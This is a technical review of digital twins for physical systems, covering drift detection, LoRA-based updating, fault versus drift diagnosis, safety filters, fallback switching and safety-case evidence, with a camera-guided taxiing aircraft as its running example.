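Chen and colleagues describe a racing car whose software combined a simple steering model with a repeatedly updated Gaussian process for δ. Because δ is used in every prediction step, its errors accumulate, as in any iterative forecast. Many online methods hold the physical parameters fixed and attribute the whole mismatch to δ, because estimating both together takes too long. The effect of a worn brake then appears in δ, where a mechanic is unlikely to look for it.

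A twin that consists of a neural network has no short list of physical parameters to correct, so engineers have to fine-tune it by continuing its training on recent data. If those data come from one snowy week, the network may get worse on dry runways, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Retraining only the last layer limits the forgetting, but it cannot help if the earlier layers fail to extract the information that now matters.

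Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a compromise. It freezes each weight matrix W and trains a small correction:

W′ = W + BA

B has r columns and A has r rows. For a 128 by 128 weight matrix, setting r to 1 reduces the number of adjustable values from 16,384 to 256. This makes the correction less able to fit noise in a small batch of data. Engineers can also recover the old network exactly by removing the correction. While the correction is active, it still affects predictions for the old conditions, so LoRA reduces forgetting but does not rule it out.

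### Detecting drift and validating the update

Updating a large network after every measurement takes a lot of computation and can make the network unstable. Many twins are therefore updated only when there is evidence of drift, a gradual or sudden change that makes the model outdated. Drift may affect only the inputs, as when more landings happen in rain, or it may affect the relationship between inputs and outputs, as when the same brake command produces less deceleration. Researchers call the second kind concept drift.

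The simplest detectors track prediction errors, for example with CUSUM, but may react only after the predictions have worsened. Others compare the distributions of recent and older data, which can reveal a change earlier but takes more data and computation. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) uses the gradient of the training loss, which shows how each new observation would change the network's weights.

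1. In normal operation, record the mean and variance of the gradients for selected weights.
2. For each new observation, update a running average of the gradients, giving the newest one a weight of 2% or 5%.
3. Calculate how far this average is from the normal mean, relative to the normal variance.
4. Raise an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold.

Random errors push the weights in different directions and largely cancel out, whereas drift tends to push them in the same direction. In a simple simulated system, the detector raised an alarm seven steps after a sudden change. It also responds to unfamiliar inputs, so an alarm does not prove that the system itself has changed.

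Continual validation means checking the twin during ordinary operation and after each update. Chen and colleagues point out in their review that a model's average error during operation may be a poor measure of how well the controller performs. Few studies test an updated model before using it for control again. The gradient-based framework does this by keeping two copies of the network.

1. After an alarm, the live copy stays in control while the software collects a batch of new data.
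2. The software fine-tunes the idle copy on this batch.
3. It collects fresh data and compares the two copies' losses on the same cases.
4. If the idle copy is significantly better at the 5% level, it replaces the live one. Otherwise, fine-tuning continues with more data.
5. After three failed attempts, the system can stop and ask for a person's help.

This test shows that the new network is better than the old one, but not that it is good enough. If drift has made the old network useless, a poor replacement could pass. The test may also overstate the significance of the improvement, because it assumes that the dependence between successive cases fades after about three steps. In the study's main application, each case is a 50-step forecast, so successive cases overlap almost completely.

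The fine-tuning method also affects later alarms. The study ran 30 simulations with two sudden changes each. With LoRA, the detector caught both changes in every run and raised false alarms in three runs. With fine-tuning of the whole network, it missed the second change in nine runs. With fine-tuning of only the last layer, it raised false alarms in 23 runs.

### A new normal or a fault

When a twin no longer matches its machine, the model may be inaccurate or the machine may be defective. *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (2025) distinguishes validation, which checks whether the model represents the machine, from fault detection, which assumes that the model is right and looks for a defect in the machine. Both compare the same predictions with the same measurements, so the size of the mismatch is not enough to determine which one is wrong.

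A twin that updates too readily can hide a fault by adjusting to it, just as it can adjust to an attacker's false readings. Suppose a hydraulic leak lowers the friction coefficient by 0.01 at each landing, and the Kalman filter with a gain of 0.39 updates the estimate every time. The estimate follows the decline, so measurements are on average only 0.026 below the twin's predictions. This difference normally has a standard deviation of 0.13, so the shift is only 0.2 standard deviations, which is too small for a three-standard-deviation alarm or a CUSUM detector with an allowance of 0.5 to detect. After 20 landings the coefficient has fallen from 0.50 to 0.30, and the twin still predicts each stop well. A twin with a fixed coefficient would reveal the leak, but it would also report a fault whenever the runway surface changed.

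One proposed solution is to estimate the fault as a separate quantity. *Hybrid Model-Data Fault Diagnosis for Wafer Handler Robots* (2024) does this for tilt and broken belts in robots that move silicon wafers. The method assumes that engineers know how the robot moves without a fault. If that normal behaviour can also change, the change may show up in the fault estimate. *Model-Based Monitoring and State Estimation for Digital Twins* (2023) similarly detects an open incubator lid by comparing a Kalman filter's estimates with the measured temperature. If the filter could also re-estimate how quickly the incubator loses heat, it might attribute the effect of the open lid to poor insulation.

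Another method runs two Kalman filters in parallel, one that assumes no fault and one that estimates a fault. *Framework for state and unknown input estimation of linear time-varying systems* (2016) describes a version that gives each filter a probability. Suppose the fault filter starts at 1%, and a reading is 40 times as likely under the fault filter as under the no-fault filter. The fault filter's probability rises to 29%, and a second such reading would raise it to 94%. This protects against overreacting to one bad measurement. But if a harmless change occurs that neither filter represents, the fault filter will probably fit the data better, because it can adjust its fault estimate to match.

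*Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) presents AnDri, a detector that uses timing to distinguish drift from anomalies. AnDri keeps a changing set of normal patterns and classifies a new pattern by how often it appears over a limited period. It can also deactivate old patterns, so that it does not gradually come to treat an occasionally recurring anomaly as normal. On six real datasets, it did as well as or better than eight other detectors. However, it cannot use frequency to distinguish a permanent fault from a permanent harmless change, because both are equally frequent.

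Engineers can also keep a frozen copy of the twin for comparison, or compare the aircraft with others on the same runway. Three hypothetical cases show what each method can distinguish. In the first, workers resurface the runway, and the coefficient falls from 0.50 to 0.40 for every aircraft. The second is the slow leak. In the third, on one landing in 20, a valve sticks and the coefficient falls to 0.05.

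| Method | Resurfaced runway | Slow leak | Sticking valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm on the updating twin's errors | Learns it | Learns it | Reports it |
| Separate fault estimate or fault filter | Reports a fault | Reports it | Reports it |
| Frequency of new patterns | Learns it | Probably learns it | Reports it |
| Comparison with a frozen twin | Reports a fault | Reports it | Reports it |
| Comparison with other aircraft | Learns it | Reports it | Reports it |

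Only the comparison with other aircraft gives the right answer in all three cases, because it uses information from outside the twin. The comparison would fail if the whole fleet had brake pads from the same bad batch. In that case, a brake pressure sensor or a test on a surface with known friction could help.

Where no such evidence is available, a twin can still update its predictions, but engineers can limit how far they may change without a person's approval. After 20 landings with the leak, the estimate is about 0.32, almost three standard deviations below the original 0.50. A limit on the total change would catch this, even though no single update looked unusual.

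### Lift twins that follow new software

Lift makers face an easier version of the problem, because they know when they have changed a lift's software. Researchers at the Simula laboratory in Norway have worked with the Spanish company Orona on twins that predict passengers' waiting times. Waiting times depend on the dispatcher, the software that assigns a lift to each call. After an update, the old twin may be wrong, but the new system has not yet produced enough data to train another from scratch.

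*Uncertainty-aware transfer learning to evolve digital twins for industrial elevators* (Xu, 2022) proposed transferring what the old twin had learned to the new one. The experiments ran ten versions of Orona's dispatcher in simulation. On average, transfer improved the mean squared error by 13.1%, and using uncertainty to select training data improved it by a further 2.7%.

*Pretrain, Prompt, and Transfer* (Xu, Ali and colleagues, 2024) extends this method, by then called RISE-DT, and applies it to cars as well as lifts. Both tasks are time-to-event prediction, which here means estimating the time until a lift reaches the waiting passenger's floor or a car collides.

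The method first gives every training example an uncertainty score and keeps the highest-scoring ones, on the theory that a network learns most from cases it finds difficult. Xu and colleagues tried three scores:

- a weighted sum of calibration and sharpness
- the spread of predictions under Monte Carlo dropout
- the spread between networks trained on different parts of the data

Selecting isolated examples would lose the sequence of events, so an attention mechanism (network layers that weigh surrounding data by relevance) adds context to each example. A high score can also mean that an example is noisy, in which case more training on it would improve the network little.

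The software then trains a source twin for the old system and a target twin for the new one. Besides penalising wrong predictions, the training loss penalises differences between the two twins' internal features and between their outputs. This pretraining uses many pairs of systems. Prompt tuning then adapts the target twin to the particular new system. The software hides the latest waiting time and asks the target twin to fill it in twice, once after the true previous waiting time and once after the source twin's prediction of it. The loss is

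(τ − τ₊)² − (τ − τ₋)²

where τ is the true time, τ₊ is the answer after the true value, and τ₋ is the answer after the source twin's value. The minus sign rewards the target twin for doing badly when it receives the old system's value, which is meant to teach it how the two systems differ.

The lift study covered 31 dispatcher versions in simulated lunchtime and morning traffic. The driving study used two sets of simulated scenarios, a simpler one with an average of 4.8 other vehicles and a more complex one with 6.5. The table gives the average Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones.

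| Version | Lifts | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 93.0 | 162.0 |
| Without transfer | 114.4 | 190.2 |
| Without selection by uncertainty | 97.1 | 170.0 |
| Without prompt tuning | 97.9 | 165.1 |
| RISE-DT | 100.3 | 174.5 |

Transfer reduced the loss the most, by 19% for lifts and 15% for driving. Selection by uncertainty reduced it by 4% and 5%, and prompt tuning by 5% and 2%. These percentages do not translate directly into seconds of waiting time.

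The benefit of selecting by uncertainty also depended on which uncertainty score was used. For one change of dispatcher, selection by Monte Carlo dropout gave a loss of 113.3, worse than the 108.8 without selection. The ensemble score worked slightly better than the others for lifts, but the calibration-and-sharpness score did almost as well and took 10 seconds to compute instead of 82.

Pretraining took about 70 hours for lifts, and prompt tuning took just under three. That is fast enough for a planned software release, but not for a fault that develops during a journey. All the lift data came from a simulator, so the study does not show how well the twin would predict waiting times in a real building.

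### Twins that start their own updates

Other twins must detect changes automatically. *Digital Twin Framework for Optimal and Autonomous Decision-Making in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Rebello, Jäschke and Nogueira, 2023) presents a twin for gas lift, in which operators inject gas into an oil well to help bring the oil to the surface. The equipment may be hundreds of metres under water, where it is hard to inspect.

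The twin's networks first learn from simulated data, and Bayesian inference then estimates the uncertainty of their predictions. In operation, the twin compares its predictions with plant data and starts learning online when the mismatch exceeds a threshold. Rebello and colleagues call this ability "cognition", and it is meant to save computation by updating the twin only when necessary. Their virtual plant was a model that others had validated on a pilot unit. Because a mismatch triggers learning, the design still needs a separate way to recognise faults such as a leaking valve.

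The main test of the 2026 framework with live and idle networks was in metal 3D printing. A laser melts a small pool of steel, and a controller adjusts the laser's power to follow a target temperature while keeping the pool's depth within limits. It uses robust predictive control, which plans ahead and leaves a margin for uncertainty, represented here by the 5% and 95% quantiles that the twin predicts. Partway through the simulated print, Chen and colleagues gradually replaced 7.3% of the steel with another grade, then counted how often the pool's depth exceeded the upper limit.

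| Updating method | Time steps above the depth limit |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| LoRA at every step | 18% |
| LoRA after drift detection, with validation | 15.5% |

Updating clearly helped, but the difference between the two LoRA methods is small and seems to be based on only one simulated print with each. Updating at every step made the pool overshoot its target temperature at the start of new layers, probably because the network had adapted too closely to the long straight stretches, which is a form of forgetting. In the simpler simulated system, however, LoRA at every step generally gave better control over the whole run because it did not have to wait for a batch of data and a validation test.

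Even the best violation rate is about three times the 5% that the controller's constraint allows, partly because of delay. The detector took about 300 steps to raise an alarm, and collecting the data for fine-tuning and validation took at least another 400. At 35.5 milliseconds per step, the old network stayed in control for about 25 seconds after the material began to change.

After each replacement, the detector needs 700 more steps, or 25 seconds, to learn what is normal for the new network. If a fault began during that time, the detector could learn it as part of normal behavior. Chen and colleagues assume that a second drastic change will not follow so soon. This is reasonable for a new batch of steel but less so for a failing machine, where one defect can cause another. They also count faults among the causes of drift, but their procedure calls for human involvement only after three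 updates have failed validation. If the network learned a fault easily, the update would therefore pass validation without anyone inspecting the machine, unless engineers also sent every drift alarm to a person.

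## Acting on uncertainty with margins, fallbacks and trials in the twin

Uncertainty estimates make a system safer only if they change what it does. The simplest way to choose a response is to compare costs. Suppose that stopping the taxiing aircraft costs 1, in any unit, and leaving the runway (here, crossing the 5-metre limit) costs 1,000. If stopping removes the risk and p is the probability of leaving the runway, continuing has an expected cost of 1,000p. The aircraft should therefore stop when

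1,000p > 1, or p > 0.001

The threshold is the loss from stopping divided by the loss from the harm that stopping prevents. Engineers also have to decide what period p covers. An aircraft that accepts a 0.001 risk of leaving the runway at each of 200 decisions has an 18% chance of leaving it at least once, if the risks are independent.

If its probability estimates are ten times too low, the software stops only when the true probability exceeds 1%. When the true probability is 0.5%, it calculates 0.05% and continues, at an expected cost of 5 rather than the cost of 1 for stopping. A modest error in the standard deviation can cause an underestimate this large. For an aircraft that appears to be on the centreline, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres gives a 0.09% chance of being over the limit. If the correct standard deviation is 2 metres, the chance is 1.2%, or 14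 times as high.

When several networks give different estimates of p, the rule requires the average estimate. If four networks give 0.01% and the fifth gives 1%, the average is 0.21%. This is above the threshold, so the aircraft should stop even though four of the five estimates are far below it.

### Margins and predictive control

Stopping is often unnecessary if the system can leave more room. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, gives the distance a warehouse robot needs to stop as

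d = vτ + v² / (2a) + m

where v is the speed, τ the delay before braking, a the deceleration and m a fixed margin. At 1.2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, a deceleration of 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres, the robot needs 0.95 metres. If a pallet blocks its view and it can rely on only 0.8 metres of clear floor, it should not continue at that speed. It could still continue at 1 metre per second, which requires 0.76 metres.

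For the aircraft, a 0.1% risk limit allows an estimated distance of up to 4.1 metres from the centreline under a grey sky, where the standard deviation is 0.3 metres. In glare, the standard deviation is 1.5 metres, so the aircraft has to stay within about 0.25 metres of the centreline.

Model predictive control applies such limits to a whole plan. At each step, software searches for the sequence of commands that minimises a cost over the next few seconds, using a model to predict the resulting states x. It carries out only the first command, then repeats the search with new measurements. The plan has to satisfy a constraint g(x) ≤ 0, where g could be the safety metric y. If x also depends on unknown disturbances w, such as gusts, engineers can write the constraint in several ways:

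- **Robust:** g(x) ≤ 0 for every w in a bounded set W
- **Chance-constrained:** P(g(x) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε
- **Tail-risk:** CVaR(g(x)) ≤ 0

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of a quantity g over a chosen share of its worst outcomes. For the worst 5%, it equals the minimum over t of t + E[max(g − t, 0)] / 0.05. Chen and colleagues describe the robust and chance-constrained versions in their review and note that both depend on the accuracy of the uncertainty model.

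The three constraints can lead to different decisions. Suppose two plans each keep the aircraft 4 metres from the centreline in 99% of cases. In the other 1%, plan A takes it to 5.1 metres and plan B to 15 metres.

| Constraint | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Robust, if W includes the rare cases | Rejected | Rejected |
| Chance of violation at most 5% | Accepted | Accepted |
| Average of the worst 5% at most 5 m | Accepted (4.2 m) | Rejected (6.2 m) |

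A chance constraint doesn't account for how bad a violation would be, so it suits limits where any violation is about equally harmful. CVaR accounts for severity but needs a good estimate of the tail, which engineers know least about. The robust version needs no probabilities, but if W is large, there may be no acceptable plan.

Risk can also accumulate over a mission even when the risk of each step is limited. In *Conformal Prediction in The Loop*, Wang and Ning (2025) set one risk limit for the entire mission. During the mission, their method recalculates the remaining allowed risk and redistributes it over the remaining steps. If the early part goes better than planned, later safety regions can be smaller.

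### Switching while recovery is still possible

Some uncertainty requires switching to a different controller. The Simplex architecture pairs a complex, high-performance controller with a simple, verified fallback, and a small decision program switches to the fallback when necessary. The fallback may only be able to stop an aircraft or hold it straight, but engineers can analyse it thoroughly.

The switch has to happen before recovery becomes impossible. Suppose the aircraft is drifting away from the centreline at 1 metre per second. The fallback takes 0.5 seconds to act and then reduces the drift by 0.5 metres per second every second. The aircraft moves 0.5 metres before the fallback acts and another 1 metre while it removes the drift, so to stay within the 5-metre limit, the switch has to happen within 3.5 metres of the centreline. At 4 metres, the aircraft is still inside the limit, but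 it will cross it even if the fallback takes over. At a drift of 2 metres per second, the fallback would need the full 5 metres.

A safety filter generalises this idea by checking every command and replacing those that would lead to a state without a safe way out. One kind uses a value function V(x), the smallest margin that the system would have from state x onwards if the best possible controller took over. It satisfies

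V(x) = min{ h(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

where h is the current margin (5 − |d| for the aircraft) and f(x, u) is the next state after command u. If the fallback in the example is the best available, V is +0.5 metres for an aircraft drifting outwards at 3 metres from the centreline and −0.5 metres at 4 metres. The filter lets the normal controller continue as long as V stays positive in the next state.

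Calculating V exactly takes too long for systems with many variables, so engineers train networks to approximate it, which makes the filter itself uncertain. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, trained five such networks for a simulated car overtaking on a two-way road. They used conformal prediction to estimate how much each network overstated safety, and subtracted that amount from its values. Without a filter, the car crashed or left the road in 46% of 50 trials. With a single filter, the rate ranged from 2% to 22%.

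The worst of the five filters had the largest correction, so it switched to its safe controller too readily. Tabbara and colleagues think this often put the safe controller in states far from danger, which were rare in its training. The ensemble let the normal controller continue if at least one of the five networks rated the next state as safe, and otherwise used the safe controller of the network with the highest safety estimate. Its violation rate was 4% (2 of 50 trials), close to that of the best single filter, but the true rate could be as high as 12% (at 95% confidence). An ensemble therefore protects against one badly trained filter, but 50 trials are too few to show whether its risk is near 1 in 1,000.

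### Filters with adaptive thresholds

A fixed threshold for V may become wrong when conditions change. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) adjusts the threshold during operation. After each step, the filter compares the safety value it predicted with one calculated from the new observation. If its recent predictions have been too optimistic, it requires a larger margin before letting the normal controller continue.

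In the harder of the two simulations, a car had to reach goals and avoid obstacles using only images. The table gives averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps each. The symbol α is the target share of steps on which the filter's error bound may fail.

| Controller | Steps rated unsafe | Steps under the safe controller | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 287 | – | 5.9 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 435 | 1.2 |
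| Adaptive, α = 0.5 | 54 | 438 | 1.0 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.2 | 36 | 424 | 1.2 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.1 | 20 | 463 | 0.8 |

The adaptive threshold cut unsafe steps by up to a factor of seven compared with the fixed one and reached only slightly fewer goals. But every filter cut the number of goals reached by more than three quarters compared with no filter. A step also counted as "unsafe" when the learned value function gave it a low value, not when a collision occurred, so an error in that function would affect both the filter and its score. The guarantee has the same weakness and covers only the long-run average, so even α = 0.1 allows the bound to fail on one step in ten.

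Beirami and Islam (2026), in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, tested a related filter on the throttle of a simulated F-16 fighter. The aircraft had to stay within 2% of its target speed for the last five seconds of a run, despite noise, delays and an altered aerodynamic model. The learned controller met this requirement in 12 of 20 runs on its own, 15 with a simple limit on throttle changes, and 19 with the conformal filter. The filter's advantage over the simple limit could be due to chance. In normal conditions, where all three always met a looser requirement, the aircraft took 6.3 seconds to settle at a new speed with the filter, up from 2.3 seconds.

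Some evidence from hardware suggests that a filter need not reduce performance. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) reports 18 episodes with a real robot in which a safety filter changed 7.8% of the commands. There were no collisions, compared with a collision rate of 27.8% with the filter off. The robot completed its task in 61.1% of episodes either way.

### Handing over, or finding out more

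A person can be the fallback only if they have enough time to take over. The three-second warning discussed earlier is close to the minimum, and many drivers need much longer. In Eriksson and Stanton's 2017 simulator study, drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels 40 metres in three seconds and about 345 metres in 25.7 seconds. An automatic fallback therefore has to keep the system safe until the person is ready. A handover suits problems that develop slowly, such as worsening weather.

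If the uncertainty is epistemic, the system may be able to reduce it before deciding. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the runway is icy, and the aircraft has a 30% chance of leaving an icy runway but no chance of leaving a dry one. If leaving the runway has a loss of 1,000 and stopping has a loss of 1, continuing has an expected loss of 3. A gentle braking test that reliably reveals ice and has a loss of 0.1 reduces the expected loss to 0.11, because the aircraft then stops only if it finds ice. No such test could reduce the uncertainty about unpredictable gusts.

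Over longer periods, engineers can collect data where epistemic uncertainty is high, as in the uncertainty-guided fine-tuning of robot policies described earlier. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) similarly proposes using a digital twin's uncertainty to choose which measurements to take or which simulations to run in more detail.

### Trying actions in the twin

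A digital twin can estimate the consequences of several actions before the machine carries one out. It starts from the machine's current estimated state and simulates each action many times, with different plausible values for whatever is unknown. The average consequence of action a is

U(a) = (1/M) Σ Φ(a, θₘ)

where θₘ is one of M sampled sets of physical properties and Φ measures the harm in the resulting simulation. Hu, Chandirasekar and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Physics Digital Twin for Human-Robot Interaction*, use this formula to decide where a robot should put down an object whose mass, friction and balance are uncertain. In their case, Φ is the extra motion that follows when the robot lets go. *On Surprising Effects of Risk-Aware Domain Randomization for Contact-Rich Sampling-based Predictive Control* (2026) describes an algorithm that replaces the average with a risk measure,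 for which CVaR would be a natural choice.

For the aircraft, one cycle might look like this, with invented times.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Update the estimates of position, speed and friction | 50 ms |
| Copy the twin's state and draw 200 sets of friction, wind and camera error | 20 ms |
| Simulate continuing, slowing and stopping with every set (600 runs) | 400 ms |
| Compare the expected costs and choose an action | 30 ms |
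| Check that the aircraft's current state still permits the action | 50 ms |
| Send the command | 50 ms |

Using the same 200 sets for all three actions ensures that differences in the results come from the actions, not from chance in the sampling. The check before the command is needed because the aircraft keeps moving during the simulations. *Darpan* (2026), a framework for twins of computing systems, includes the same check and can start a new cycle if the check fails. *OpenTwin* (2026), a twin for mobile phone networks, also measures how far it has drifted from the real network, since a harmful action could pass a trial in an outdated twin.

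The cycle takes 0.6 seconds, during which an aircraft drifting sideways at 1 metre per second moves 0.6 metres. If the cycle may end in a switch to the fallback, it has to start while the aircraft is within 2.9 metres of the centreline instead of 3.5. If the calculation misses its deadline, the fallback should take over without waiting for the result.

Suppose the aircraft leaves the runway in 6 of the 200 simulations in which it continues, and in none of those in which it slows or stops. Continuing then has an expected cost of about 30, so the software can safely reject it. But the trial cannot show that slowing is safe enough, because zero failures in 200 runs are compatible with a true probability of 1.5%, 15 times the threshold.

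More simulations would help, but they take time. As calculated earlier, estimating a probability of 1 in 1,000 to within 20% takes about 96,000 cases. Hu and colleagues simulated 1,024 short scenes in 2.2 seconds, and at that rate 96,000 would take about three and a half minutes for each action. Their final check before releasing an object takes 0.55 seconds and tries only three sets of physical properties for each of seven positions. If an object has a 20% chance of toppling in a given position, it will stay upright in all three trials about half the time. Quick trials can therefore rule out clearly bad actions, but engineers have to prepare decisions about rare events in advance.

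### A drone that spares its damaged wing

Kapteyn, Pretorius and Willcox (2020), in *A Probabilistic Graphical Model Foundation for Enabling Predictive Digital Twins at Scale*, did most of the planning in advance. Their digital twin represents a fixed-wing drone that must make a series of turns. A steep turn loads the wings with three times the drone's weight (3g), and a gentler one with twice its weight (2g). The steep turn is faster but more likely to worsen any damage.

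They first fitted the twin to a real drone in a laboratory by measuring its wings, loading one to see how far it bent, and making it vibrate. The bending test raised the estimated stiffness of the carbon fibre by 0.73% and greatly reduced its uncertainty. In operation, the twin uses 24 strain gauges to estimate damage in two regions of the right wing, each of which may have lost 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80% of its stiffness.

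Before the mission, software calculates the best turn for each state of damage z by dynamic programming, working backwards from the end of the mission:

J(z) = max over turns of [ reward now + expected J(next z) ]

The reward favors low strain and fast turns. Under the resulting rule, the drone makes 3g turns until the first region has lost 60% of its stiffness, then 2g turns. During flight, the drone only has to estimate the damage and look up which turn to make.

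In a simulated mission, the twin switched to gentler turns within two time steps of when the true damage required it, although the damage did not develop exactly as the twin's model assumed. Its damage estimate for the second region remained uncertain but did not affect the decision, because that region has little influence on the wing's strength. The damage and in-flight strain readings were simulated, so the study does not show how a real damaged drone would perform. The twin also cannot represent damage outside the two regions.

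### Trials before action on real robots

Several projects have since used simulation to choose or check the actions of real robots. In *Real-World Deployment of Massively Parallel Sampling-Based MPC for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, Dierking, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) had a robot arm push a T-shaped block into position. A graphics processor simulated 1,024 possible command sequences at a time, and the arm received a new plan 8 to 10 times a second. They compared four search methods by their average error over six real runs.

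Simulating contact between the arm and the block accurately required time steps of at most 0.025 seconds, so the planner could plan only a short way ahead. Dierking and colleagues also tried to learn the block's mass and friction during the task by comparing several simulated blocks with the real one. This failed because simulated blocks with high mass moved little and could seem to match the real block by chance. Varying how close the arm has to be before contact begins worked better and improved the final position.

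Other projects test a complete program in simulation before running it on a robot. *A High-Fidelity Digital Twin for Robotic Manipulation Based on 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2026) reports success in every simulated trial and in 9 of 10 trials on a real arm. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review, cites a study in which programs succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials and 62 of 80 real ones. The review adds that researchers rarely measure how well such results transfer.

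*RESET* (2026) measured how often simulated and real outcomes agree by recreating each real trial in simulation. The outcomes matched in 95% of 80 trials on one robot and 90% of 80 on another. The first robot succeeded in 91% of its real trials, so the simulation was only 4 percentage points more accurate than always predicting success. The second robot succeeded in 76%, so its simulation was 14 points more accurate than the same baseline. On a third robot, a humanoid, programs succeeded in 84% of simulated trials but only 33% of real ones.

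A trial in a twin therefore needs a safeguard that does not depend on the twin. *MATTERIX* (2026), a twin for chemistry laboratories, runs each task in simulation first, and the real robot stops if the measured force exceeds a limit.

### When caution is the hazard

Stopping can also be dangerous. A car that brakes for no reason may cause a rear-end collision, and an aircraft stopped on a runway is in the way of the next one. The cost rule can include this risk. If stopping has a 0.05% chance of causing an equally bad accident, the threshold for stopping rises from 0.1% to 0.15%.

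Frequent false alarms also change how people behave. Suppose one monitor detects 99% of dangerous situations but raises so many false alarms that operators act on only half of its warnings. It prevents fewer accidents than a monitor that detects 90% and whose operators act on nine out of ten warnings. Engineers also react to false alarms, as Uber did with its braking delay.

Overestimating risk can cost more than underestimating it. Suppose the true probability of leaving the runway is 0.02% in 9,900 of 10,000 taxi runs and 0.5% in the other 100. The table gives the expected total cost when the software can only continue or stop, and when it can also slow down. Slowing costs 0.1 and removes 90% of the risk.

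| Estimated probabilities | Continue or stop | With slowing as a third option |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2,080 | 1,248 |
| Ten times too low | 2,480 | 2,040 |
| Ten times too high | 10,000 | 1,288 |

If the software can only continue or stop, risk estimates that are ten times too high make it stop the aircraft on every run. This prevents about two runway departures but causes 9,900 extra stops, which is worthwhile only if a departure is at least 5,000 times as bad as a stop. The objection is therefore right about such systems. If the software can also slow the aircraft, it should do so when the probability of a departure exceeds about 0.01% and stop only above 0.9%. Overestimating the risk tenfold then raises the total harm by just 3%, because most of the unnecessary responses are slowdowns, which do little harm.

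## What uncertainty estimates can show in a safety case

Before an aircraft may taxi by camera, its makers have to convince people outside the team that it is safe enough. They can do so with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the aircraft, the main claim could be that at one airport, in daylight and without snow, it crosses its 5-metre limit in at most one taxi run in 100,000. Engineers divide this claim into smaller ones until each can be supported directly by a test, a calculation or a record.

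*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes ready-made patterns for arguments about deep networks, using an object detector for automated parking as the example. According to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), an argument is valid under the UL 4600 safety standard for autonomous products if every claim has supporting evidence based on objective data.

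### Four premises

An uncertainty estimate contributes to a safety case through an argument with four premises:

1. Hazardous errors come with high reported uncertainty.
2. The monitor notices in time.
3. The response is safe.
4. Operation resembles the conditions of testing.

To support the claim that hazardous errors come with high uncertainty, engineers have to collect hazardous errors and count how many exceeded the alarm threshold. Good average calibration is not enough, because ordinary images dominate the average. The claim fails when all the networks make the same mistake, as they did with the temporary centreline. Or uses the term "silent failure" for cases where software authorises an action that the true situation does not permit, or that the available evidence does not justify, and the system carries on as normal. In one example, a warehouse robot plans a shortcut from an out-of-date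 map. A check of the instruction finds nothing malicious, and the low-level controller accepts the speed because it relies on the same map.

Whether a monitor raises the alarm in time depends on how long the fallback needs to recover. Engineers need to compare the time of the alarm with the last moment at which the fallback could still recover, using closed-loop runs and a threshold fixed beforehand. In the lane-keeping study described earlier, alarms became less reliable as the required warning time grew. *CUBICS* (2026) points out that monitors typically report only whether the system has violated a constraint, not how probable a failure is. It adds that the software's estimate of the current conditions may be uncertain. If the thresholds for snow and rain differ, that uncertainty also affects the alarm.

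To show that the fallback is safe, engineers have to test it from the states in which alarms occur, not just from the centreline. They also have to check that it does not depend on the camera that caused the alarm.

The last premise, that operation resembles testing, requires a written list of permitted conditions, a check that the software recognises when it leaves them, and regular comparison of operational data with test data. Engineers can make this premise false by changing the software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that testing supports a reliability claim only for the version tested. A new controller can also invalidate a coverage guarantee from conformal prediction.

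A hazardous error can take the aircraft over its limit if any of these premises fails, so the failure rates add up. Suppose such an error occurs in one taxi run in 1,000. If the uncertainty stays low in 0.5% of these cases, the alarm comes too late in 0.3%, and the fallback response fails in 0.2%, then 1% of hazardous errors take the aircraft over its limit. That is one run in 100,000, just enough to support the main claim. A perfect fallback response would reduce the 1% only to 0.8%.

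### The zero-failure bound

The simplest evidence for the main claim would be a long record without a failure. If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none during an exposure T is e^(−λT). The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = 3.0 / T

To support a rate of one in 100,000, the aircraft therefore needs about 300,000 runs without a violation. Aviation regulators expect failures that could destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or 342 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night. One failure raises the 3.0 in the formula to 4.7, and a second raises it to 6.3.

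Dividing the argument into premises does not reduce this burden by itself. To show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of hazardous errors get through, engineers need 299 such errors, all of them caught. At one error per 1,000 runs, that again takes about 300,000 runs. With the argument divided, however, engineers can provoke errors on purpose, for example by taxiing on a closed runway towards a low sun or past misleading markings, and might collect 299 in a few weeks. The result applies in service only if the provoked errors resemble natural ones, and engineers still need separate evidence that hazardous errors occur in only one run in 1,000.

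Another way to reduce the testing required is to take into account what engineers knew beforehand. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) compares methods for showing that a self-driving car has a low enough rate of fatal crashes. The classical method requires 275 million miles without a death to show that the rate is no higher than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the US average. Conservative Bayesian inference, which combines test results with a cautious version of the engineers' prior beliefs, requires 69 million.

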